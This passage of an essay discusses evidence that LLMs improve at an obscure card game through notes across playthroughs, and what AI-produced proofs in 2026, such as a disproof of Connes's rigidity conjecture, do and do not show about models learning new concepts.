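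Models have quickly become better at learning from notes. In July, Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) reported that leading models played Earthborne Rangers, an obscure and complicated card game, up to 30 times without improving. By October, according to Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, Claude Opus 5.5 completed 5 more of the game's 21 objectives when it had ten playthroughs instead of two, and other leading models completed 2 to 3 more. The models could carry lessons forward only through notes and automatic summaries. GPT-6 Astra also worked out how to use one card to avoid much of the game's difficulty, which no earlier model had fully managed. Epoch AI then banned the card.

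These results are evidence that a frozen model can get better at an unfamiliar task with practice. They are weaker evidence that it can learn new concepts, because the models had the rulebook, and drawing cards and managing a deck are familiar from other games.

### What the AI proofs of 2026 show

Byrnes wrote in early 2026 that LLMs had not yet given mathematicians useful new ways of thinking. Since then, AI models have settled several famous open problems. An OpenAI model's disproof of Connes's rigidity conjecture shows what such results establish and what they leave open. Alain Connes conjectured that, for certain infinite groups, an algebra built from the group completely determines the group. To disprove this, the model had to show that two different groups of this kind can have the same algebra.

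Nobody had shown that such a pair existed, so the model did not copy the answer from its training data. A long proof also introduces its own definitions and intermediate results, which later steps have to use correctly. The proofs therefore show that an LLM can go beyond repeating or lightly editing known results and build several levels on top of material it has just produced.

But the training data included groups and their algebras, along with decades of work on the conjecture. The proof combines known concepts to reach a new result, which is consistent with Byrnes's argument. It does not show that a model trained without the concept of a group could read about it in its context and reach the same result. It also does not show that a model could invent a concept as useful as the group and then use it for the next century of mathematics.

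When a commenter raised an earlier AI success in mathematics, Byrnes pointed out that the system had relied on Lean, a program that checks proofs, whereas human mathematicians made progress for thousands of years without such a program. A proof checker is an excellent selector for proofs because it rejects every invalid step, but it provides no way to judge which new definitions are worth keeping. A system could score a definition by how much it shortened later proofs, but only after someone had found those proofs.
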